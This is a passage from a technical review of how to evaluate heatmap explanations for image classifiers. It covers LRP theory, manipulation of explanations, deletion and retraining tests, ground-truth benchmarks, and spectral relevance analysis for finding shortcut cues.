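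Zheng and colleagues prove that when there are very many neurons with random weights that favour no direction, such a rule gives approximately the input itself, apart from its scale. They also prove that if the relevances in one layer resemble its activations, the result in the layer below will be closer to its own input than if the relevances were random. This second theorem assumes that the neurons' weight vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random weights but less so of trained ones.

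On this account, randomising the upper layers changes little because random weights also align with the input. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, heatmaps from a fully random network resembled the photograph even more than those from the trained network, which kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. They conclude that these methods show which information from the input the network still uses, rather than how much each pixel contributed.

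They present two experiments as evidence against the earlier explanations. In the first, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, for example by keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The heatmaps lost much of their content, whereas they take rank-one convergence to predict no change. In the second, they started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10 percent of a layer's nonzero activations. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started from lower layers but were the same when it started from upper layers, which contradicts the idea that large activations are decisive.

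The first experiment is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues than it seems, because their theorem excludes matrices with zero columns or with columns at right angles, and removing nearly all the weights is likely to create both. The second experiment fits their theory, since under rank-one convergence any two starting vectors in the upper layers should lead to the same heatmap. It counts against the explanation by Binder and colleagues. The two remaining accounts, convergence and alignment, are compatible for the z⁺-rule, because convergence explains why the starting class no longer matters and alignment explains why the shared heatmap looks like the object.

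Even if the alignment account is right, such heatmaps can still help trace a photograph through the network. Zheng and colleagues examined a picture of a loupe that the network had labelled "tub". As they started the backward pass from higher and higher layers, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. This suggests where the mistake arose, although it is an interpretation of one picture.

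### Changing the heatmap without changing the output

The heatmap can also fail in the opposite way, by changing when the network's output hardly does. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that hardly visible changes to a photograph can give it almost any heatmap. They altered a picture of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat, and another picture so that its heatmap became a line of text announcing the manipulation. The network's classifications stayed the same, and its outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

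The tests covered six methods on VGG-16, with 100 photographs each, including LRP with the z⁺-rule and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. For all six, altering the pixels could change the heatmap without changing the prediction, and other networks gave comparable results. The z⁺-rule is vulnerable despite its insensitivity to the upper layers, probably because its heatmap depends on activations in the lower layers, which the altered pixels affect directly. A doctor who relied on a heatmap to check a diagnosis could therefore be misled by it even though the prediction was unchanged.

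Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the function. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network this surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. A small step along the surface can cross many corners, which changes the gradient's direction while the output stays constant.

Rounding off the corners limits the effect. One replaces each ReLU with the softplus function

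$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows and bends more gently when $\beta$ is small. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the αβ-rule.) For a gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the heatmaps of two images with the same output differ by at most $\beta C d$, where $C$ depends on the weights and $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface. Halving $\beta$ halves this bound.

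Their defence uses the smooth function only to compute the heatmap and leaves the classifier unchanged. With $\beta$ around 1, it largely recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated photographs for both LRP and gradients, although the proof covers only gradients. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad, which gave similar protection, averages the heatmaps of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap instead, but this is considerably harder.

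Smoothing protects against altered images, but someone who controls the network can also manipulate its explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that training can change a model's explanations arbitrarily. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The gradient includes how the network's score changes in directions that lead off this surface, and the network's outputs on the surface do not determine those changes. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on every realistic image and still have very different gradients, so a company could train a biased classifier to produce innocuous heatmaps.

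## Testing heatmaps by removing pixels

A heatmap can depend on the class and on every layer of the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. The deletion test checks the highlighting directly by removing the pixels with the highest relevance. If the network's score depends on those pixels, it should fall quickly. The test only compares the network's scores, so it doesn't require knowing the correct heatmap.

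### How the test works

A program ranks the pixels, or small patches of pixels, by relevance. It replaces the top-ranked patch with something uninformative, such as grey or random colours, and records the new score. It then replaces the second patch as well, and continues in this way for $L$ steps. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, define as

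$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Suppose an image has a score of 10, and removing three patches in the order given by one heatmap lowers it to 6, 3 and 2. The drops are 0, 4, 7 and 8, so the AOPC is 19/4 = 4.75. If another heatmap ranks the same patches differently and the score falls to 9, 7 and 2, the AOPC is 3. It is lower because this heatmap ranks the most important patch last.

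Many papers report the area under the curve instead, and a lower value is better. *LAYER* (2025), which explains a network for medical images of back pain, averages the scores before and after each step. This gives 5 for the first heatmap above and 7.33 for the second. The paper also runs an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the most relevant parts first, so a larger area is better. Another variant removes the least relevant parts first, so the score should stay high for as long as possible.

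All these tests use only the order of the relevances, not their size. In the small network from the section on LRP, all five rules rank the first input above the second. Replacing the inputs with zero in that order changes the score from 1 to −2 and then to 0, so every rule has an AOPC of 1.33, although the relevance of the first input ranges from 1 to 7 across the rules. A deletion test therefore cannot check conservation, or whether one pixel should have twice the relevance of another.

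### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues used an early version of the test on their networks for classifying digits. Almost every pixel in these images is either white (−1) or black (1), so they could remove the evidence in a pixel by reversing the pixel's sign. They point out that photographs have no such natural replacement. For example, covering part of a photograph with a grey box would remove the evidence of a flower but not of a grey road.

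When Bach and colleagues flipped the most relevant pixels first, the score for the correct digit fell fast, and at some point the network chose another digit. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero lowered the score much more slowly. In another test, on 1,011 images of a 3 and 983 of a 4, they flipped only the relevant pixels outside the pen strokes. The score again fell fast, and the flips turned a 3 into an 8. For this reason, they decided against judging heatmaps by how well they match the outline of the object.

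A similar test used negative relevance. It explained images of a 3 as if the class were "8" and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance. After enough flips, the network classified the digit as an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The result was a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

This test suits the method unusually well. The heatmaps came from LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. Flipping pixel $i$ changes its value by $-2x_i$, so within one linear region the score falls by exactly $2R_i$, and no other pixel ranking could lower it faster. The experiment shows that this relationship still holds when many pixels are flipped at once, which was not obvious, but it does not compare LRP with any other explanation method. Bach and colleagues see a mild bias in their favour, because networks learn digits well and probably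 rely on much the same shapes as people do.

### Three methods on photographs

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and to competing methods. They divided each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the patches with random colours, and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7 percent of the image. They repeated the random filling ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

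The test images were 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet competition), MIT Places and SUN397. The Caffe reference network classified the first collection, and a network trained on MIT Places classified the other two. The heatmaps came from sensitivity analysis, the backward method of Zeiler and Fergus, and two forms of LRP, the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) and LRP-ε (ε = 0.01 and ε = 100).

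LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of the αβ-rule. Zeiler and Fergus's method came second. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than removing patches in random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's gradients are unreliable there because it was trained on other photographs. They publish the AOPC results as curves, without the numbers, but give numbers for a second measure, the file size of the compressed heatmaps.

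| Average JPEG size in kilobytes | Sensitivity | Zeiler and Fergus | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| SUN397 | 25 | 20 | 14 |

They take a small file as a sign that a heatmap has little noise. File size does not measure faithfulness, since a blank heatmap would compress best.

The AOPC result is better evidence because the test does not depend on conservation and LRP's developers used the settings from their earlier paper without tuning them. But they compared their own method with two older ones, and one of these, sensitivity analysis, was not designed to measure contributions. They left out gradient × input, the method most similar to LRP-ε with a small ε, so the result does not show how much the propagation rules add. They also explained only the predicted class. A heatmap that highlights the same object for every class can do well in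 such a test, so the αβ-rule's good result is compatible with the convergence that Sixt and colleagues later measured for it.

### Why damaged images lower the score

The main objection to the deletion test is that networks are not trained on photographs with missing pixels. The score may fall because the altered image differs from the training images, even if the removed pixels carried little information.

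Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 percent. The original network therefore lost about 63 of the 76 points because it had not been trained on such images, and at most 13 because information was missing.

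Although every heatmap method faces the same handicap, the comparison between them may be unfair, because different heatmaps damage the image in different ways. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by LRP's developers, compared methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling in the removed pixels from their surroundings. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial effects, which LRP and a method that covers parts of the image avoided. A steep early drop can thus mean that a heatmap has found pixels whose removal disrupts the network's prediction even though the object remains recognisable.

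*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random order to a comparison on VGG-16 to expose the same flaw. It concludes that isolating single pixels contributes to the drop, as does the information they carry. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) warns that a patch of solid colour on a microscope slide does not look like tissue. It still lists AOPC, insertion and deletion among the ways to show that a highlighted region influences a prediction.

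### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the most relevant 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels replaced in the same way, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

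Hooker and colleagues illustrated the advantage of retraining with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 inputs were informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative inputs, 75 percent of the total, had been removed.

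On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing the pixels chosen by any of three popular methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop) reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did, at every level of removal. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute 15 heatmaps from noisy copies of the image, then one averages their squares and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they caution against applying their results to methods they left out.

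ROAR has a different weakness: it no longer tests the network that the heatmaps explain. If a network recognises cats by the left eye alone, a correct heatmap highlights only that eye. After that eye is removed, a new network can learn to use the right eye, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and reply that testing several levels of removal should reveal it as a sudden drop in accuracy. That works only if the heatmap eventually ranks the right eye highly too, which a correct heatmap of this network would not do. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly distinguishes AOPC, which measures one particular network, from ROAR, which indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

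Retraining is also expensive. The study needed 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

### What the holes give away

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good heatmap marks as important removes the object but leaves a hole in its place. A retrained network can still classify the image from the hole's position, so the removed pixels appear unimportant.

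To test whether this happens with real images, they trained a network on the holes alone, giving it the positions of the pixels a heatmap had selected but none of the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy reached almost 80 percent with heatmaps from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

Their remedy is to make the holes hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

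$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the exact averages.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlations between the results.

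| Rankings compared | Average colour | Blended from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the usual replacement by an average colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings, so a researcher's conclusions could depend on which order they chose. Blending made the rankings agree much more closely. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, so Rong and colleagues skip it in their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

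A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement between the two orders. Rong and colleagues think some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being as good at finding relevant ones. The eight methods were all versions of integrated gradients or Guided Backprop, so this study does not show where LRP would rank either.

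### Blurred heatmaps score better

ROAR and ROAD can also rate a heatmap as better after a change that adds no information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heatmaps without using the image, the label or the network. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Replacing each relevance value with the largest value nearby worked almost as well.

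Another experiment by Song and colleagues used no heatmap, so a defender of the tests could not explain its result by saying that blurring may improve a ranking by averaging out noise, without adding information. They removed parts of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained the network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
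|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 76% | 66% |
| 50 percent | 71% | 28% |
| 90 percent | 62% | 5% |

Neither choice depends on the network, but the rectangle looks like a far better explanation because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. A network can reconstruct a scattered pixel from its surroundings, but not the middle of a large hole. This also helps explain how random pixels could be such a misleading baseline. A method that selects compact regions can easily beat them even if it has not identified what the network uses.

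Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. They expect the underlying problem to affect deletion tests without retraining too. LRP's z⁺-rule and LRP-γ produce smoother heatmaps than gradient × input, which may explain part of their lead in deletion tests. Removing whole patches reduces the advantage of smoothness, since every method then removes small squares, but the squares may still be more clustered for some methods than for others.

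### Settings that change the ranking

In the small network, the choice of replacement value can reverse which ranking is better. With zero as the replacement, the first input should rank higher, since removing it lowers the score and removing the second raises it. If the inputs lie between 0 and 3 and the test uses 3 as the replacement, changing the first input raises the score to 15, and changing the second lowers it to −2. The AOPC is then −8.33 if the first input goes first and −2.67 if the second does, so the second should rank higher. Both results are correct because the two tests measure the effects of different changes, as was the case with different root points.

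The choice of replacement also changes how real heatmaps rank. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) compared two replacements, removing the most relevant pixels first. Gradient × input ranked highest when the average colour replaced the pixels, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked highest with random colours. Deep Taylor decomposition and sensitivity analysis were indistinguishable with the average colour, but sensitivity analysis did better with random colours. It had come last in the 2015 comparison with LRP, which used the same kind of random replacement on different images.

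Samek and colleagues had already tried four replacements on SUN397 and measured the gap in score between removing the least relevant patches first and removing the most relevant first. Blurring patches hardly lowered the score, and filling them with the average colour lowered it only gradually. The other two replacements, both random colours, produced much larger gaps. The researchers chose uniformly random colours because they considered a region relevant if replacing it arbitrarily reduces the score. The trial used only LRP heatmaps, so it does not show whether another replacement would suit other methods better.

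The effect of the replacement colour depends on patch size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into segments and filled some of them with colour. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all segments, and the difference grew with the number of segments. Small segments are nearly uniform, so filling them with their average colour barely changes them, and a one-pixel segment would not change at all. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that tests with similar names differ in patch size. AOPC usually removes square patches, while common deletion and insertion tests remove single pixels that may lie far apart.

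The order of removal also affects the result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* found that both ways of replacing removed pixels gave the same ranking of methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first, but not when the most relevant were. The paper concludes that the two orders measure different things.

Recent studies use several settings. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes a result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide that a method outperforms others under one replacement and does worse than them under another. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which includes two versions of LRP, removes up to 90 percent of the pixels, starting with the least relevant, and also applies ROAD in both removal orders.

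### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

LRP still does well in some recent tests. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes existing heatmap methods and identifies the pixels whose importance provably withstands small changes to the image. On ResNet-18, removing the top pixels from LRP or RISE, which hides random parts of the image, caused the steepest initial drop in the network's confidence, while removing those from Grad-CAM caused the smallest. This result is more credible than most because the paper proposes a certification procedure, not a rival to LRP.

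The paper also warns that the test can mislead. For heatmaps taken from the network's last layer, the first removal step usually changed the prediction, even for some methods that located the object poorly. The paper suggests that the grid-like pattern of these heatmaps leaves artefacts in the image that disrupt the network.

*MambaLIFT* (2026) compares a new method with LRP on VMamba, an image network that passes information along sequences of patches without using attention. The comparison uses MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such networks. On 1,000 photographs, the new method scored higher than MambaLRP for both versions of VMamba when the average colour replaced the removed pixels. The paper tests its own method, but the settings were chosen on separate images and the replacement was specified in advance, which limits the room for favourable choices. The decision to rank pixels by the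 absolute value of their relevance is more debatable, because a pixel that counts strongly against the class is then removed early, although removing it should raise the class score.

Methods often come first in tests run by their own developers. LRP did so in 2015, AttnLRP led the deletion test on a vision transformer in the paper that introduced it, and BiCAM beat LRP in its own introductory paper. One cause may be that researchers tune their own method more carefully than the others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) addresses this by using the same search for good settings for its own method, LRP-γ and other established methods. It tries the candidate settings on separate VGG-16 heatmaps and keeps those with the best average rank in pixel flipping or in locating the object. This is fairer to LRP, but it also favours settings whose heatmaps do well in a deletion test, even if their shape gives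 them an advantage.

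## Testing heatmaps against known answers

Deletion tests evaluate a heatmap by giving the network damaged images. Researchers can also test heatmaps on intact images, using a task for which they already know where the evidence is. They can generate the images themselves, choose a system whose equations they know, or plant a misleading cue in the training data and check whether the heatmaps reveal it.

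### Artificial scenes with labelled objects

Arras, Osman and Samek built such a task in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They started from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes for testing networks that answer questions about pictures. Each scene in their benchmark shows 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects differ in colour, material, size and shape, and are placed at random, often partly hiding one another. The software that draws the scene records which pixels belong to which object, and the software that writes the question records which objects the answer depends on. Together, these records give an exact mask of the relevant pixels.

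The benchmark has 10,000 scenes. Its 39,761 simple questions each ask about one property of one object, such as the material of a small cyan sphere. Its 100,000 complex questions also involve counting, comparing and locating objects, so it is debatable which objects the mask should include. To count the objects to the left of a grey cube, for instance, a network has to find both the cube and the objects it counts. Arras and colleagues therefore made three masks for each complex question, from narrow to broad.

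They measure accuracy in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that lies inside the mask, much like the share inside a box that Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If $G$ is the set of $K$ pixels in the mask and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance, then

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}.$$

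Suppose an object covers four pixels with relevances of 3, 2, 2 and 1, one background pixel has a relevance of 8, and all other pixels have none. The mass accuracy is 8/16 = 0.5. The four highest relevances are 8, 3, 2 and 2, and three of them lie on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. The single background pixel therefore lowers the mass accuracy more than the rank accuracy.

Both measures need one non-negative number per pixel, but a colour image yields three relevances per pixel, some of which may be negative. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and kept whichever gave each method its best result. For mass accuracy, this was usually a sum of squares. Squaring makes a heatmap look more accurate if its highest values are on the object. If one object pixel has a relevance of 3 and one background pixel has a relevance of 1, the object's share is 75 percent before squaring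 and 90 percent after. The mass accuracies below are therefore not the shares of the score that each method assigned to the object.

### Scores on the simple questions

The network answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. The table gives the average mass accuracy for the correct answers, for those the network was extremely confident in, and for those about large objects.

| Method | All correct answers | Confident answers | Large objects |
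|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Grad-CAM and the backward method of Zeiler and Fergus did worst by a wide margin. LRP also did best on the complex questions. With the two narrower masks, its mass accuracy was at least 0.11 higher than that of integrated gradients.

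The best combination of LRP rules was the one from deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the zᴮ-rule at the pixels and the z⁺-rule everywhere else. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower accuracy, but using it in every layer performed very poorly, so the result supports particular rules rather than LRP in general.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on this same benchmark, without setting aside separate questions for the final comparison. This gives each method its best chance, but a user who doesn't know the right answers can't tune a method this way. The choice of settings can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 with an all-zero reference and 0.71 with the average colour of the scenes as the reference. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend.

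Object size also affects the comparison. The gradient scores 0.36 lower than LRP over all correct answers but only 0.09 lower for large objects. This may be partly because scattered relevance is more likely to land on a large object than on a small one.

As a weaker check, Arras and colleagues measured how much relevance fell on any object, whether or not the question was about it. LRP, the z⁺-rule and integrated gradients each placed more than 90 percent of their relevance on objects, and no other method exceeded 73 percent. When these three methods missed the right object, they mostly highlighted another object instead of the background.

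### Why the right object is not proof

A mask marks the part of the image a network needs to answer the question, which may differ from the part a trained network uses. Arras and colleagues argue convincingly that the difference is small in their benchmark. The background carries no information, and an object's colour is visible only on the object. When they restricted the test to questions about colour, the accuracy of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. The network therefore very probably uses the target object.

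A heatmap can score well without revealing this use. A program that read the question, found the object and coloured it in would score 1.0 on both measures, even for a network with random weights, because both measures compare the heatmap only with the scene. The z⁺-rule depends on the network more than this program does, but Sixt and Landgraf found that the rule's heatmaps in a similar network followed the question and hardly changed with the answer. The masks also don't show which part of an object matters. A network might recognise metal by its bright reflections, but a heatmap that highlighted only the dull side of a metal sphere would still score 1.0.

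Innani and colleagues separate the two issues in their review of AI for pathology. *Causal validity* means that changing the highlighted region changes the model's prediction. *Causability* means that the explanation helps an expert reach a clinically meaningful understanding, for example because it agrees with established diagnostic criteria. An explanation can have either property without the other. A pathologist may well agree with a heatmap that marks a tumour, but to confirm that the model used the tumour, one has to cover it and see the prediction change. CLEVR-XAI tests agreement with a mask, so it complements deletion tests but cannot replace them.

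### A forecasting network for a system with known equations

If researchers know the equations behind the data, they can check the size and sign of each relevance as well as its location. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a study from August 2026 by Higgs, Jones and colleagues, does this for the Lorenz-63 system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

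The state of this system circles within one of two lobes and crosses irregularly to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change can determine which lobe it enters. Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. The network outputs three numbers instead of class scores, so each number has its own explanation in terms of the three inputs.

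The equations determine how strongly each variable in the true forecast depends on each variable in the starting state. From these true derivatives, Higgs and colleagues calculated three sets of reference values without using the network:

- the derivative itself, as the counterpart of sensitivity analysis
- the derivative times the current value, as the counterpart of gradient × input and LRP
- the average derivative on the way from the mean state, times the distance from it, as the counterpart of integrated gradients and Shapley values

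The product $xy$ in the third equation shows why one set would not be enough. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, its derivatives are 3 and 2. Gradient × input assigns the whole product, 6, to each factor, as it does in transformers, while the average derivative times the distance from zero assigns half, 3, to each. All three calculations are correct, so knowing the equations completely does not determine a single true explanation.

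The study compared three versions of LRP. One used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two differed only in the penultimate layer, where one used LRP-γ and the other used the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The explanations from LRP-ε and LRP-γ correlated at 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with 0.68 for the αβ-rule. With signs ignored, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. Changing the rule in one layer was therefore enough to alter the explanation considerably.

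Each method agreed best with the reference values for its own family. In the two families that measure contributions, excluding the αβ-rule, the sizes of the values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. Signs were less informative, because 65 to 76 percent of them agreed even with the other family's reference.

Much of this agreement follows from the design, because each reference applies a method's own formula to the true derivatives. If the network has learned derivatives close to the true ones, gradient × input has to match its reference. The αβ-rule does not match its reference, which is more informative. Higgs and colleagues point out that this rule discards opposing contributions, whereas weather and climate depend on a balance of opposing processes. They think the rule could still help identify what drives an extreme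 event such as a heatwave.

Another finding concerns the network more than the methods. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly small disturbances grow in different directions. This growth is most uneven in the crossing region between the lobes. As the unevenness increased, six of the seven explanation methods agreed better with the matching reference, even though forecasts became somewhat less accurate (unevenness had a correlation of 0.23 with forecast error). Within the lobes, errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well there even if its derivatives are wrong.

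This complicates any test against known equations, because a difference between the explanation and the reference may come from either the method or the network. A method that correctly showed the network's mistake would score worse for it. Part of the pattern may also come from the study's measure of agreement, which compares directions and ignores overall size. Where one direction dominates the true derivatives, a network can score well by learning only that direction.

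### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Heatmaps are most useful when a classifier relies on something nobody intended. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared in the corner of the horse photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, related to the bag-of-words classifiers in the first LRP paper.

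Such a classifier is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the fault if the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and carry the same tags. A few heatmaps may not reveal it either, because the heatmap for a photograph without a tag may look sensible.

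Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large number of heatmaps into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the steps. The program computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image, often at reduced size, and measures the similarity of each pair, for example as

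$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $S$ as the table of similarities and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, it then calculates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering method can use to group the heatmaps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.

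For example, four heatmaps might form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. If each heatmap's similarity to itself is ignored, the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues suggests two groups, and the second eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates the pairs.

This procedure works well for a copyright tag because the tag appears in much the same place in many photographs, while the horses do not. Heatmaps that highlight the tag therefore resemble one another and form a group. A person still has to work out what the heatmaps in the group have in common.

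The result is a hypothesis about the classifier that one can test by editing photographs. If the tag matters, removing it should lower the score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of something else should raise that score. The heatmap makes this test practical by showing what to edit.

Delzer and Bender also describe automating the editing with a program that changes an image as little as possible until the classifier switches to another class. In one example, the classifier labeled faces as smiling or not smiling, and its training images carried a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the program left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder. The edit points to the classifier's cue without a heatmap, but the program needs a generative model of the images to keep its edits realistic.

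### Planting cues and trying to remove them

In the same April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested how well researchers can detect and correct such faults when data are scarce. They trained networks on five image collections, each with a valid feature and a planted misleading cue.

| Images | What the network should use | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | brightness of the square | brightness of the background |
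| Faces, smiling or not | mouth | boldness of a watermark |
| Faces, blond or not | hair colour | gender |
| Tissue, with or without cancer | signs of cancer | colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Ovarian follicles, two stages | layers of cells | size of the follicle |

The follicle images already contained their cue. For the other collections, Delzer and Bender chose 1,000 images for training and validation so that the cue strongly predicted the class. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98 percent of one class and 2 percent of the other. In the asymmetric version, it was rare in one class and appeared in half of the other.

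Each combination of class and cue forms a group. A network that relies entirely on a symmetric cue gets two of the four groups right and the other two wrong, so its average accuracy across the groups is 50 percent. The network for smiling faces came close to this on new images, with a group average of 51.3 percent and an accuracy of 7.3 percent in its worst group, although it had classified 94.0 percent of the validation images correctly. For the tissue network, the same three figures were 55.3, 9.2 and 99.0 percent. Both networks had clearly learned the cues, but this could not be seen from their validation accuracy.

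Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to find the images in which the cue contradicted the class. Their heatmaps came from concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that can restrict the backward pass to selected channels of a layer. SpRAy worked well for the squares, finding 19 of the 20 exceptions in the symmetric version. It did much worse for the smiling faces. Ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, but SpRAy picked out 30 faces, and only 6 of those were correct. For blond hair, with gender as the cue, it produced no usable groups.

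Even the successful cases took considerable effort. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. The results also depended heavily on which layer the relevances came from. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

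In some of the apparent failures, the heatmaps may have revealed cues that the experiment's designers had not planned. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class. In the blond-hair images, it grouped them by background colour, which Delzer and Bender suspect was also correlated with the class. If the networks used these features, scoring SpRAy by the planted cue alone would underrate it. A network can also ignore a cue in some images that contain it, so a correct heatmap need not match a label that only records whether the cue is present.

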